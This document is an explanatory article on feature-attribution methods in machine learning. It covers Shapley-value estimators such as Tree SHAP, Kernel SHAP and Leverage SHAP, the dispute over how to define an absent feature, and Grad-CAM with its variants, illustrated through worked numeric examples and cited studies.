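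Deep SHAP is fast because it avoids evaluating subsets, but its scores can be wrong for the network even when they are correct for every component. For example, a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, might compute 2*a* + *b* − 2 and replace a negative result with zero. If both inputs are 1 and both references are 0, the sum rises from −2 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. Because *a* accounts for two thirds of the rise in the sum, Deep SHAP assigns 2/3 to *a* and 1/3 to *b*. But neither input alone raises the output above zero, so the exact Shapley values are 1/2 each. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

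### How Tree SHAP made the method practical

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. For these, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes SHAP values exactly and quickly. How it handles absent features is easiest to see in a single small tree.

Suppose a tree first checks whether an applicant's income is below 30,000 dollars, which is true of 40% of the training data. For these applicants, it then checks whether debts exceed 10,000 dollars, which is true of half of them. The tree predicts a default risk of 0.6 for low income with high debts, 0.2 for low income with low debts, and 0.1 for everybody else. The prediction to explain is 0.6.

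The algorithm follows the applicant's branch when a feature is known, and otherwise averages both branches, weighted by their shares of the training data. With only the debts known, the output is 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.30. With only the income known it is 0.40, and with neither known it is 0.22. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 0.24 for income and 0.14 for debts, which add up to the rise from 0.22 to 0.60.

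An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the features appear on the path through the tree. Here it gives 0.18 for income and 0.20 for debts, which reverses the ranking. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this method tends to give too little credit to splits near the root. It also violates consistency. Because the order depends on the tree, a change that makes the model rely more on a feature can lower that feature's score.

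Tree SHAP handles all feature subsets in one descent of the tree, avoiding the exponential time needed to run through the tree separately for each subset. At each split, subsets that contain the splitting feature follow the applicant's branch, while those that lack it divide between the branches. The algorithm records only the proportion of subsets that reaches each node, with a separate record for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At a leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the record to find how much that feature's presence changes the leaf's contribution. By additivity, a feature's score for an ensemble that sums its trees is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

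The number of steps grows at most in proportion to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* the maximum depth. The kidney disease model had 2,300 trees of depth 5 at most, so *TLD*² is about 1.8 million. It had 333 features, and the number of subsets of those features has 101 digits.

Tree SHAP's speed made it feasible to explain every row of a dataset, and its values have no sampling noise. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that reliable model-agnostic estimates for the kidney dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time, and estimates of interaction values more than three years.

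The scores are exact for the sum of the trees, which in a boosted-tree classifier is usually in log-odds. A score of 1 can therefore mean a rise in probability from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%. Lundberg and colleagues note that no simple adjustment converts these scores exactly to the probability scale. They provide a second algorithm for transformed outputs, which treats the features as independent and compares the input with background rows one by one. Its running time grows with the number of rows, and they used 200.

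More recent work on fast exact methods includes *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values to a chosen precision for product games, where the value of a subset is a product of one factor per feature. Each leaf of a decision tree defines a game of this kind. The method runs on both CPUs and GPUs.

### The most accurate estimators for other models

For models without a structure that makes SHAP values easy to compute, most recent progress comes from choosing better subsets of features to evaluate and fitting a more flexible model than a weighted sum.

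Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large subsets more often than the rest, a choice that Musco and Witter call heuristic. Their Leverage SHAP instead picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. These probabilities match the subsets' leverage scores, a statistical measure of how much each data point can influence a regression. The number of evaluations that guarantees a good fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The bound on the error in the scores is looser when a weighted sum describes the model badly.

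The Leverage SHAP paper tests the method on tree models, for which Tree SHAP computes the exact scores. On a census dataset, with ten model evaluations per feature, basic Kernel SHAP had an average squared error of 6.0% of the scores' total squared size. The improved version in the SHAP library had 1.0%, and Leverage SHAP had 0.4%. Because these errors are squared, 1.0% corresponds to an error of about 10% of the scores' overall size, which is enough to swap the ranking of features with close scores. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the library's version.

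In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) replaced the weighted sum with an ensemble of decision trees. Their method trains the trees to predict the model's output from the list of present features, then computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It uses sampling to estimate the difference between these values and the model's own, and adds that difference as a correction. When the trees imitate the model well, the correction is small, and so is its noise. The method's error was up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. With few model evaluations, the trees have too little training data, and Kernel SHAP does better.

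One reason the library's Kernel SHAP outperforms the basic version is paired sampling. Whenever it evaluates a subset of features, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explained why this helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on half the difference between the output for each subset and the output for its complement, and pairing removes everything else about the model's behaviour. In the running example, the half-differences are (0.3 − 0.9)/2 = −0.3 for "not" and (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15 for both words. They add up to −0.45, the score for "not".

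The OddSHAP estimator fits only the relevant part, including the interactions that seem largest. With about 100 evaluations per feature, it ranked best on average among eleven estimators across eight tasks. On a health-survey model with 79 features, Leverage SHAP's squared error was about 11 times as large as OddSHAP's, and permutation sampling's was about 60 times as large.

All these methods fix how they sample before any outputs are known. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose the next pair of subsets. It uses a statistical model of the unknown outputs to pick the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the scores. Over 14 tasks with 14 to 111 features, it had the lowest combined error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

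However, choosing the pairs takes time, up to about 15 minutes on the larger tasks with 8,192 evaluations. When the methods had equal total time, ShapleyOG did better if each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second, but OddSHAP did better if each took a hundredth. Other methods also beat ShapleyOG on a few small tasks, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

An analyst explaining a real black-box model has no exact Shapley values to compare with, so must estimate the error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) modifies Kernel SHAP so that it never draws the same subset twice, which makes it possible to calculate a margin of error for each score with standard survey statistics. This margin covers only the error from sampling subsets. It doesn't account for the choice of baseline or address the objections to exact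 Shapley values that a later section discusses.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

SHAP scores explain one prediction, but users often want to rank the features for the whole model. They usually compute the scores for every row of a dataset and average the absolute values for each feature. Positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. In a linear model, each feature's signed scores average exactly zero over the background data. Medical studies often report such rankings. For example, *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank* used Tree SHAP to list the 15 features that contributed most to its best model for each prediction period.

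The average doesn't show how a feature's influence is distributed. A feature that shifts the prediction by 0.01 for each of 1,000 people has the same average as one that shifts it by 1 for ten people and not at all for the other 990. Lundberg and colleagues found that in their mortality model, which covered 14,407 people, many laboratory measurements ranked low overall but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people with extreme values. A user who deleted low-ranked features to simplify the model could remove the ones that matter most for those people.

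The average also doesn't show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the prediction, or whether the same value affects different people's predictions differently. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk of death more in younger people than in older people. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend plots with one dot per person. A summary plot, often called a beeswarm, shows the spread of scores for each feature. A dependence plot shows a feature's scores against its values, and vertical spread among dots at the same value suggests that the feature interacts with others.

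Even a full plot shows only what moves the predictions, and a feature can move them a great deal without making them more accurate. SAGE, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides the model's predictive performance among the features. It uses the same Shapley formula, but it values each subset of features by how well the model predicts across the dataset with only those features.

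Lundberg and colleagues applied the same idea to single predictions to monitor a model of how long hospital procedures take. They divided each prediction's error among the features and tracked the results over time. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, the swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the error attributed to the room feature changed abruptly. They also found a problem they had not introduced, in a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. This feature at first reduced the model's error and later increased it, because changes in technology and staffing had altered how long the treatment took.

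## What does it mean to leave a feature out?

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. A model that scores loan applicants by income, debts and age, for example, needs all three. Somebody has to decide what output to use when a feature is left out, and that decision can determine which features get credit.

### Four definitions of an absent feature

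Let *x* be the input to explain, *S* the set of features that count as known, and *x_S* their values. There are four common ways to define the value *v(S)*:

- Fixed baseline: *v(S)* = *f*(*x_S*, *b*_rest). The absent features take their values from one reference input *b*.
- Marginal sampling: *v(S)* = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest)]. The absent features take their values from rows of background data, whatever the known features are, and the method averages the outputs.
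- Conditional sampling: *v(S)* = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]. The average covers only cases that match the input on the known features.
- Retraining: *v(S)* = *f_S*(*x_S*), where *f_S* is a new model trained on the features in *S* alone.

A fixed baseline needs only one model run per subset. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), people often set the baseline to zero or to the average of the data. Zero can be a strange choice, since no living patient has a blood pressure of zero.

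Marginal sampling needs one model run per background row. Kernel SHAP takes the values of all the absent features from the same row, so if an applicant's income and debts are both absent, their replacements fit each other but may not fit the applicant's actual age. LIME's tabular sampler draws each column separately, so the sampled income and debts may not fit each other either.

Conditional sampling requires a model of the data as well as the model under study. To fill in an income for a 17-year-old without debts, the analyst has to estimate what such people earn, and then do the same for every other subset of features. Retraining takes the most computation, because 20 features would require more than a million models, one for each subset.

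Many papers call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and computes the marginal one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) still defines SHAP by the conditional formula. A paper that gives this definition may therefore report scores computed with the marginal formula.

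### Credit for a feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of the difference. Two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The model returns *x₁* and ignores *x₂*. Its output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0.5 on average.

| Definition | Nothing known | Only *x₁* | Only *x₂* | Both | Score of *x₁* | Score of *x₂* |
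|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional rows differ only where *x₂* alone is known. Marginal sampling draws *x₁* from the background, where half the values are 0, and gets 0.5. Conditional sampling gets 1 because *x₂* = 1 implies *x₁* = 1. Under conditional sampling, *x₂* therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. Retraining gives the same scores as conditional sampling if the outcome to predict is *x₁*, because a model trained on *x₂* alone would learn to return *x₂*.

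This seems to contradict Shapley's dummy requirement, which says that a player who never changes the total receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the requirement applies to the game *v*, not the model *f*. In the conditional game, *x₂* does change the total.

### Inputs that cannot exist

Marginal sampling avoids this problem but creates another. To find the value of *x₁* alone, it runs the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. This does no harm if the model ignores *x₂*. But suppose a second model also returns *x₁*, except that it returns 10 for (1, 0). The two models agree on every input that occurs. With only *x₁* known, the second model's average output is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, and its marginal scores are 2.75 for *x₁* and −2.25 for *x₂*. Its conditional scores are 0.25 each, the same as the first model's.

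The same thing happens with real data. When the software explains a prediction about a 17-year-old, it may keep the age and borrow a doctorate from a background row. No training example resembles this person, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Almost any borrowed value for the third column breaks that relationship. A developer can also exploit the model's behaviour on such inputs to hide discrimination, as a later section describes.

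Software settings can make the inputs even stranger. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses census data in which each occupation has a numerical code. Replacing the background data with cluster averages would have produced fractional codes, which the model would have treated as no occupation, so Patel used 40 real rows instead. If each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, LIME can generate rows with two occupations or none.

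### The dispute over the right definition

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling on causal grounds, by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Age may influence income in the world, or a third factor may influence both, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output. To measure the effect of one entered number, an experimenter would set it and leave the others alone. Averaging over the others then gives exactly the marginal formula. This doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world. It also implies that the marginal formula, which SHAP's software uses and its theory treats as an approximation, is the correct quantity to compute.

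Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that *v(S)* should be the best guess at the prediction from the features in *S* alone. The conditional average minimises the squared error of that guess. They estimate this average by fitting a normal distribution to the data, giving more weight to training rows that resemble the input, or combining the two. In a simulation with ten skewed and correlated features, the best combination had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 1.181 for Tree SHAP.

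The choice mattered on real data too. In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, Aas and colleagues found a customer for whom one group of related features raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional scores, but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

The simulation can't settle the dispute, because each group's test relied on the definition it was meant to support. Aas and colleagues measured error against exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues ran similar tests on linear models but took each feature's weight times its distance from the average as the truth, and marginal sampling came closer to that.

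Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the uniqueness theorem cannot settle the dispute either. They also found practical faults in conditional sampling when it uses the raw data without smoothing. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and although the model used only three of the ten features, the conditional scores gave credit to the other seven as well. If none of a patient's exact values occurs elsewhere in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

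Conditional scores can even move in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, the model computes 100*x* + *y* and the data contain three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising *y* from 0 to 1 while *x* stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but *y*'s score falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because *y* = 0 occurs only with *x* = 1, so it is a sign of a high output.

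Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline. They proved that, under minor technical conditions, it gives the only scores that meet a longer list of requirements about the model itself. For instance, features the model doesn't use score zero, and changing a feature's units doesn't change the scores. The user still has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no choice is compelling.

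Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional sampling a catch-22. They object that conditional sampling needs extra modelling and that its scores depend on which columns the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1. Each gets a score of 0.375. If the analyst adds a column *C* that always equals *B*, the predictions don't change, but the conditional scores become 0.42 for *A* and 0.17 each for *B* and *C*, so *B* and *C* together get less than *B* got alone. If *B* were a protected characteristic and *C* a harmless-looking substitute, two auditors could report different figures for the same model depending on whether they included *C*.

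Knowledge of causes is one way to decide between such copies. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that setting a feature should also shift whatever that feature influences. In the two-feature example, *x₂* then gets 0.25 if it causes *x₁*, and nothing if *x₁* causes it. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists marginal, conditional and causal filling as the three methods in common use. It calls causal filling "interventional", the word that SHAP's software uses for marginal sampling. Few analysts know the causal structure of their data, though, and Kumar and colleagues consider dependence on such knowledge a serious limitation of a related proposal.

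### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to leave a feature out depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so a feature the model doesn't use should get a score of zero. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares little about the particular model and wants to see every gene that carries relevant information.

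They tested both cases. For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because in a logistic regression the marginal score equals the change in log-odds that the replacement causes.

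In a biological test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

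The distinction resolves much of the dispute, and when the features are independent, both definitions give the same scores, so there is no need to choose. But the problem of impossible inputs remains, because a marginal score can be true to the model and still reflect how the model treats combinations of feature values that no real person has.

### Tree SHAP's two modes

Tree SHAP's path-dependent mode, described in the previous section, follows both branches when a split uses an absent feature and weights them by their shares of the training data. The interventional mode instead uses marginal sampling, which combines the input with rows of background data.

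The loan tree from the previous section shows how they differ. It checks income first, and checks debts only for people with low incomes. Half of those people have high debts. Suppose only 20% of the other applicants do. Another tree could check debts first and income second and still make the same prediction for everyone.

| Method | Score for income | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income checked first | 0.24 | 0.14 |
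| Path-dependent, debts checked first | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Exact conditional, either tree | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Changing the order of the checks reverses the path-dependent mode's ranking, even though the model's predictions stay the same. In the original tree, if only income is known, the mode uses the share of low-income applicants who have high debts, which is the conditional answer, but if only debts are known, it uses the share of all applicants who have low incomes, which is the marginal answer. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces this to a hidden assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the others.

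In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues built a similar pair of trees and showed that path-dependent scores do not converge to either the marginal or the conditional values as the dataset grows. The path-dependent scores are exact, but only for a definition of absence that depends on how the tree is built.

Interventional scores depend only on the model's predictions and the background data, but they take longer to compute and involve impossible inputs. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. Since version 0.47, the default setting has been "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Omitting the background data therefore changes what the scores mean. Another Python library, shapiq, offers the same two modes and uses the path-dependent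 one by default.

### The background data set the question

Even with marginal sampling, the scores depend on the choice of background rows. The 130-square-metre flat from the earlier example got +60,000 dollars for its area because the average flat in the dataset had 100 square metres. If the background contains only flats from a wealthy district where the average is 140, the same flat gets −20,000 dollars for its area. The first score measures how much the area raises the price relative to a typical flat in the dataset, and the second how much it lowers the price relative to a typical flat in that district.

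Analysts can choose a baseline that keeps certain features from receiving credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal against a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, such as age. Those features then score zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

By contrast, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output over any single reference input, because a single input can be arbitrary. But Kumar and colleagues had already pointed out that the average may not be an outcome anybody would expect. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.5, which the model never returns.

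Routine data preparation can also change the background. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Without changing the model, Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bins and rounded each age to the middle of its bin. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, this is the same as explaining a person with a rounded age against a background of rounded ages. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. Yet depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of the 120 kept the same class while their score for age moved further than it did in 95% of reruns without rounding. The ranking of the features hardly changed.

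## How does Grad-CAM find the image regions behind a class score?

Grad-CAM runs a network once to get a class score, works backwards from the score to one of the network's layers, and combines the values in that layer into a heatmap. LIME and SHAP's general estimators instead remove parts of an input and run the model again, so somebody has to choose what replaces the missing parts. Grad-CAM avoids this choice because it doesn't remove anything. It also takes far less computation than repeated runs, but it requires a network whose layers preserve the layout of the image.

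### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces one feature map. The values in the map, called activations, are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The gradient of the class score has a separate value for each position in each map.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, because its maps respond to meaningful patterns such as object parts and still record where they occur. Let *y* be the score for the chosen class before the softmax, the function that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. A probability depends on every class's score, whereas *y* belongs to one class. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of *y* over all *Z* positions of a feature map *Aₖ* to get that map's weight:

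αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU( Σ αₖ · Aₖ )

Finally, the software scales the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The ReLU discards positions where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. These positions often belong to other objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left this step out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. To see the discarded evidence, a user can reverse the sign of the gradients. The heatmap then highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

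The output *y* need not be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a model that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered its red lower part, the one for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

Grad-CAM generalises Class Activation Mapping (CAM), a method from 2016. CAM works only on networks that average each of the last feature maps to a single number and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages:

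y = Σ wₖ · (1/Z) Σ Aₖ(i, j)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives the contribution of each position, and the CAM heatmap is Σ *wₖ* · *Aₖ*. In such a network the gradient is *wₖ*/*Z* at every position, so Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's apart from a constant factor, which scaling removes. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged, but using CAM on a network with other final layers requires replacing those layers and retraining. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, this raised the share of misclassified images from 30.38% to 33.40%.

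### What the averaging loses

Outside CAM's type of network, the gradient can vary across a feature map. Suppose the last layer has two 2×2 feature maps. Map A has an activation of 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its gradient is 0.5 everywhere. Map B has an activation of 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and its gradient is 3 at the bottom right and −1 elsewhere.

Map A's weight is 0.5. Map B's weight is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 0, so map B adds nothing to the heatmap.

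| Position | Gradient × activation, map A | Gradient × activation, map B | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Other two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to solve this problem. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and adds up the products over all maps, without averaging:

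heatmap = Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

If a single layer of weights turns the feature maps into the class score, the gradients are those weights, and their products with the feature-map values are the terms that the network adds up. The score in the example is then 6.5 plus a constant. The bottom right contributes 6 and the top left contributes 0.5, but Grad-CAM leaves the bottom right blank and gives the top left the strongest colour.

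Averaging the gradients can also highlight a position that contributes nothing. If a map's gradient is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, its weight is 1. An activation at the bottom left then appears in the heatmap even though changing it slightly would not affect the score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in a trained network. They built a variant of VGG-16 and fixed at zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 24% of the image (the "dead zone") could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% without this change. They then made images with one animal in the dead zone and another of the same species above it. They measured the strength of the heatmap in the dead zone relative to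 the whole heatmap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Grad-CAM averaged about 22, six of its variants averaged between 18 and 56, and HiResCAM scored 0.

The case for averaging is that it produces smoother heatmaps that cover more of the object. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the largest gradient in each map instead of the average, they located objects slightly less well, perhaps because a maximum is more sensitive to noise. In Draelos and Carin's own results, crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps judged Grad-CAM's bigger and smoother for most classes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped more with the true outlines of objects (31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on another).

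Draelos and Carin reply that outlining an object and explaining a prediction are different tasks. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct explanation highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. This is a strong reply for anyone who wants to find faults in a model, but someone who only needs a rough outline of the object has good reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

The dispute affects fewer networks than the title of Draelos and Carin's paper suggests. Many common designs, including ResNets and DenseNets, end in the way CAM requires, and for these, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to modify both their test networks to make the methods differ. HiResCAM's guarantee also covers only networks with a single layer of weights after the last feature maps, which excludes the standard VGG-16.

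Each filter combines neighbouring values, so after many layers a position in the feature map depends on a wide area of the image. Even a correct score for that position therefore does not show exactly which pixels affected the output. In the network with the dead zone, HiResCAM left 61% of the image blank, although only 24% of it had no effect on the output.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the methods available in 2016. In one test, they kept the pixels with at least 15% of the heatmap's maximum value and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error for VGG-16's first guess was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 57.20% with CAM, which used a modified version of the network. Grad-CAM's error includes the 30.38% of images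 that the network misclassified. Among the images that the network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was right about 62% of the time.

The Grad-CAM paper also used the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the named class. In its version, a method could also score by producing a heatmap with a low maximum for a class absent from the picture, which counted as rejecting that class. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, and a rival method called c-MWP in 60.30%.

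Both tests measure whether the heatmap finds the object, which is evidence about the model only if the model relies on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. They covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed, and compared the resulting occlusion maps with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the patches identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for the rival methods.

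Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the existing methods. The ranking supports this, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so many patches that strongly affected the score must have ranked low in the heatmap, or the reverse. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because it shares the problems of replacing absent features described in the previous section, and its maps change with the size of the patch. The researchers tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

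### The dog in the "airliner"

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a photograph of a dog and a cat to mislead VGG-16. People cannot notice the change, but the network classified the picture as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. Yet the Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat.

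Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation. The heatmap can still locate the dog, which is useful, but it doesn't explain why the network answered "airliner". Grad-CAM shows where the evidence for a chosen class lies, but it doesn't show whether that evidence decided the output.

The gradient comes from the score for "boxer" alone, so the heatmap doesn't reflect how much higher the score for "airliner" is. Scaling then stretches the values to between 0 and 1, however small they were, so the heatmap for a class with almost no probability can look as vivid as the one for the predicted class. For the same reason, comparing the colours in two heatmaps doesn't show which image contained more evidence. Unlike SHAP scores, the heatmap values also don't add up to the prediction.

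A user should therefore read each heatmap together with the probability of its class, starting with the class the network predicted. Finer-CAM, a more recent variant, addresses part of the problem by explaining why one class scores higher than a similar class.

### Coarse maps and the choice of layer

VGG-16's last feature maps have 14 rows and 14 columns. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, although the cell's value depends on a larger area of the image. Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image, which gives the coloured overlay smooth edges but adds no information about the network. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to train a model that outlines objects, the model missed thin bicycles, which they attribute to the coarse grid. For some people in the images, it outlined only the face, perhaps because the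 face was the most distinctive part.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to local details rather than objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation became steadily worse at earlier layers of VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, most neighbouring layers gave similar heatmaps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its grid.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail in another way, by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. This method traces the class score back to individual pixels and passes on only positive gradients. It shows fine details but gives almost the same picture for "dog" as for "cat". Multiplying by the heatmap keeps only the details in the region highlighted for the chosen class, such as the stripes of a tiger cat.

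Guided Grad-CAM's sharper picture is not necessarily a better explanation. Draelos and Carin cite research showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Guided Grad-CAM also failed randomisation tests, described in a later section, that plain Grad-CAM passed. Its correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.261, hardly higher than Grad-CAM's 0.254.

### Variants of the weights

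Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) introduced Grad-CAM++. They observed that Grad-CAM often highlights only part of an object, or misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class. They illustrate the cause with three feature maps of 80 positions each. The maps respond to parts of an object that cover 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear fainter in the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum to give small parts more influence.

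To compare Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM, Chattopadhyay and colleagues darkened each image wherever the heatmap was weak and ran the network again. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. However, the test favours large heatmaps, because a heatmap at full strength everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no drop.

Most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM seems to come from ignoring negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the method's position weights for 10,000 images and found that they were nearly always close to one half, so the weighted sum is almost proportional to a plain sum. In a similar darkening test on 4,219 images, the network's output for the correct class was 24% higher with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM, but only 6%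 higher than with a version of Grad-CAM that ignores negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ formula.

In the example with two maps, ignoring negative gradients raises map B's weight from 0 to 3/4. The heatmap then has 1.5 at the bottom right and 0.5 at the top left, which is the correct order. But if map B's activation were at the top right, where the gradient is −1, the heatmap would show 1.5 there, even though that activation lowers the score.

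Lerma and Lucas also found software that uses only positive gradients under the name Grad-CAM, and software that takes the gradient after the softmax. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from different formulas.

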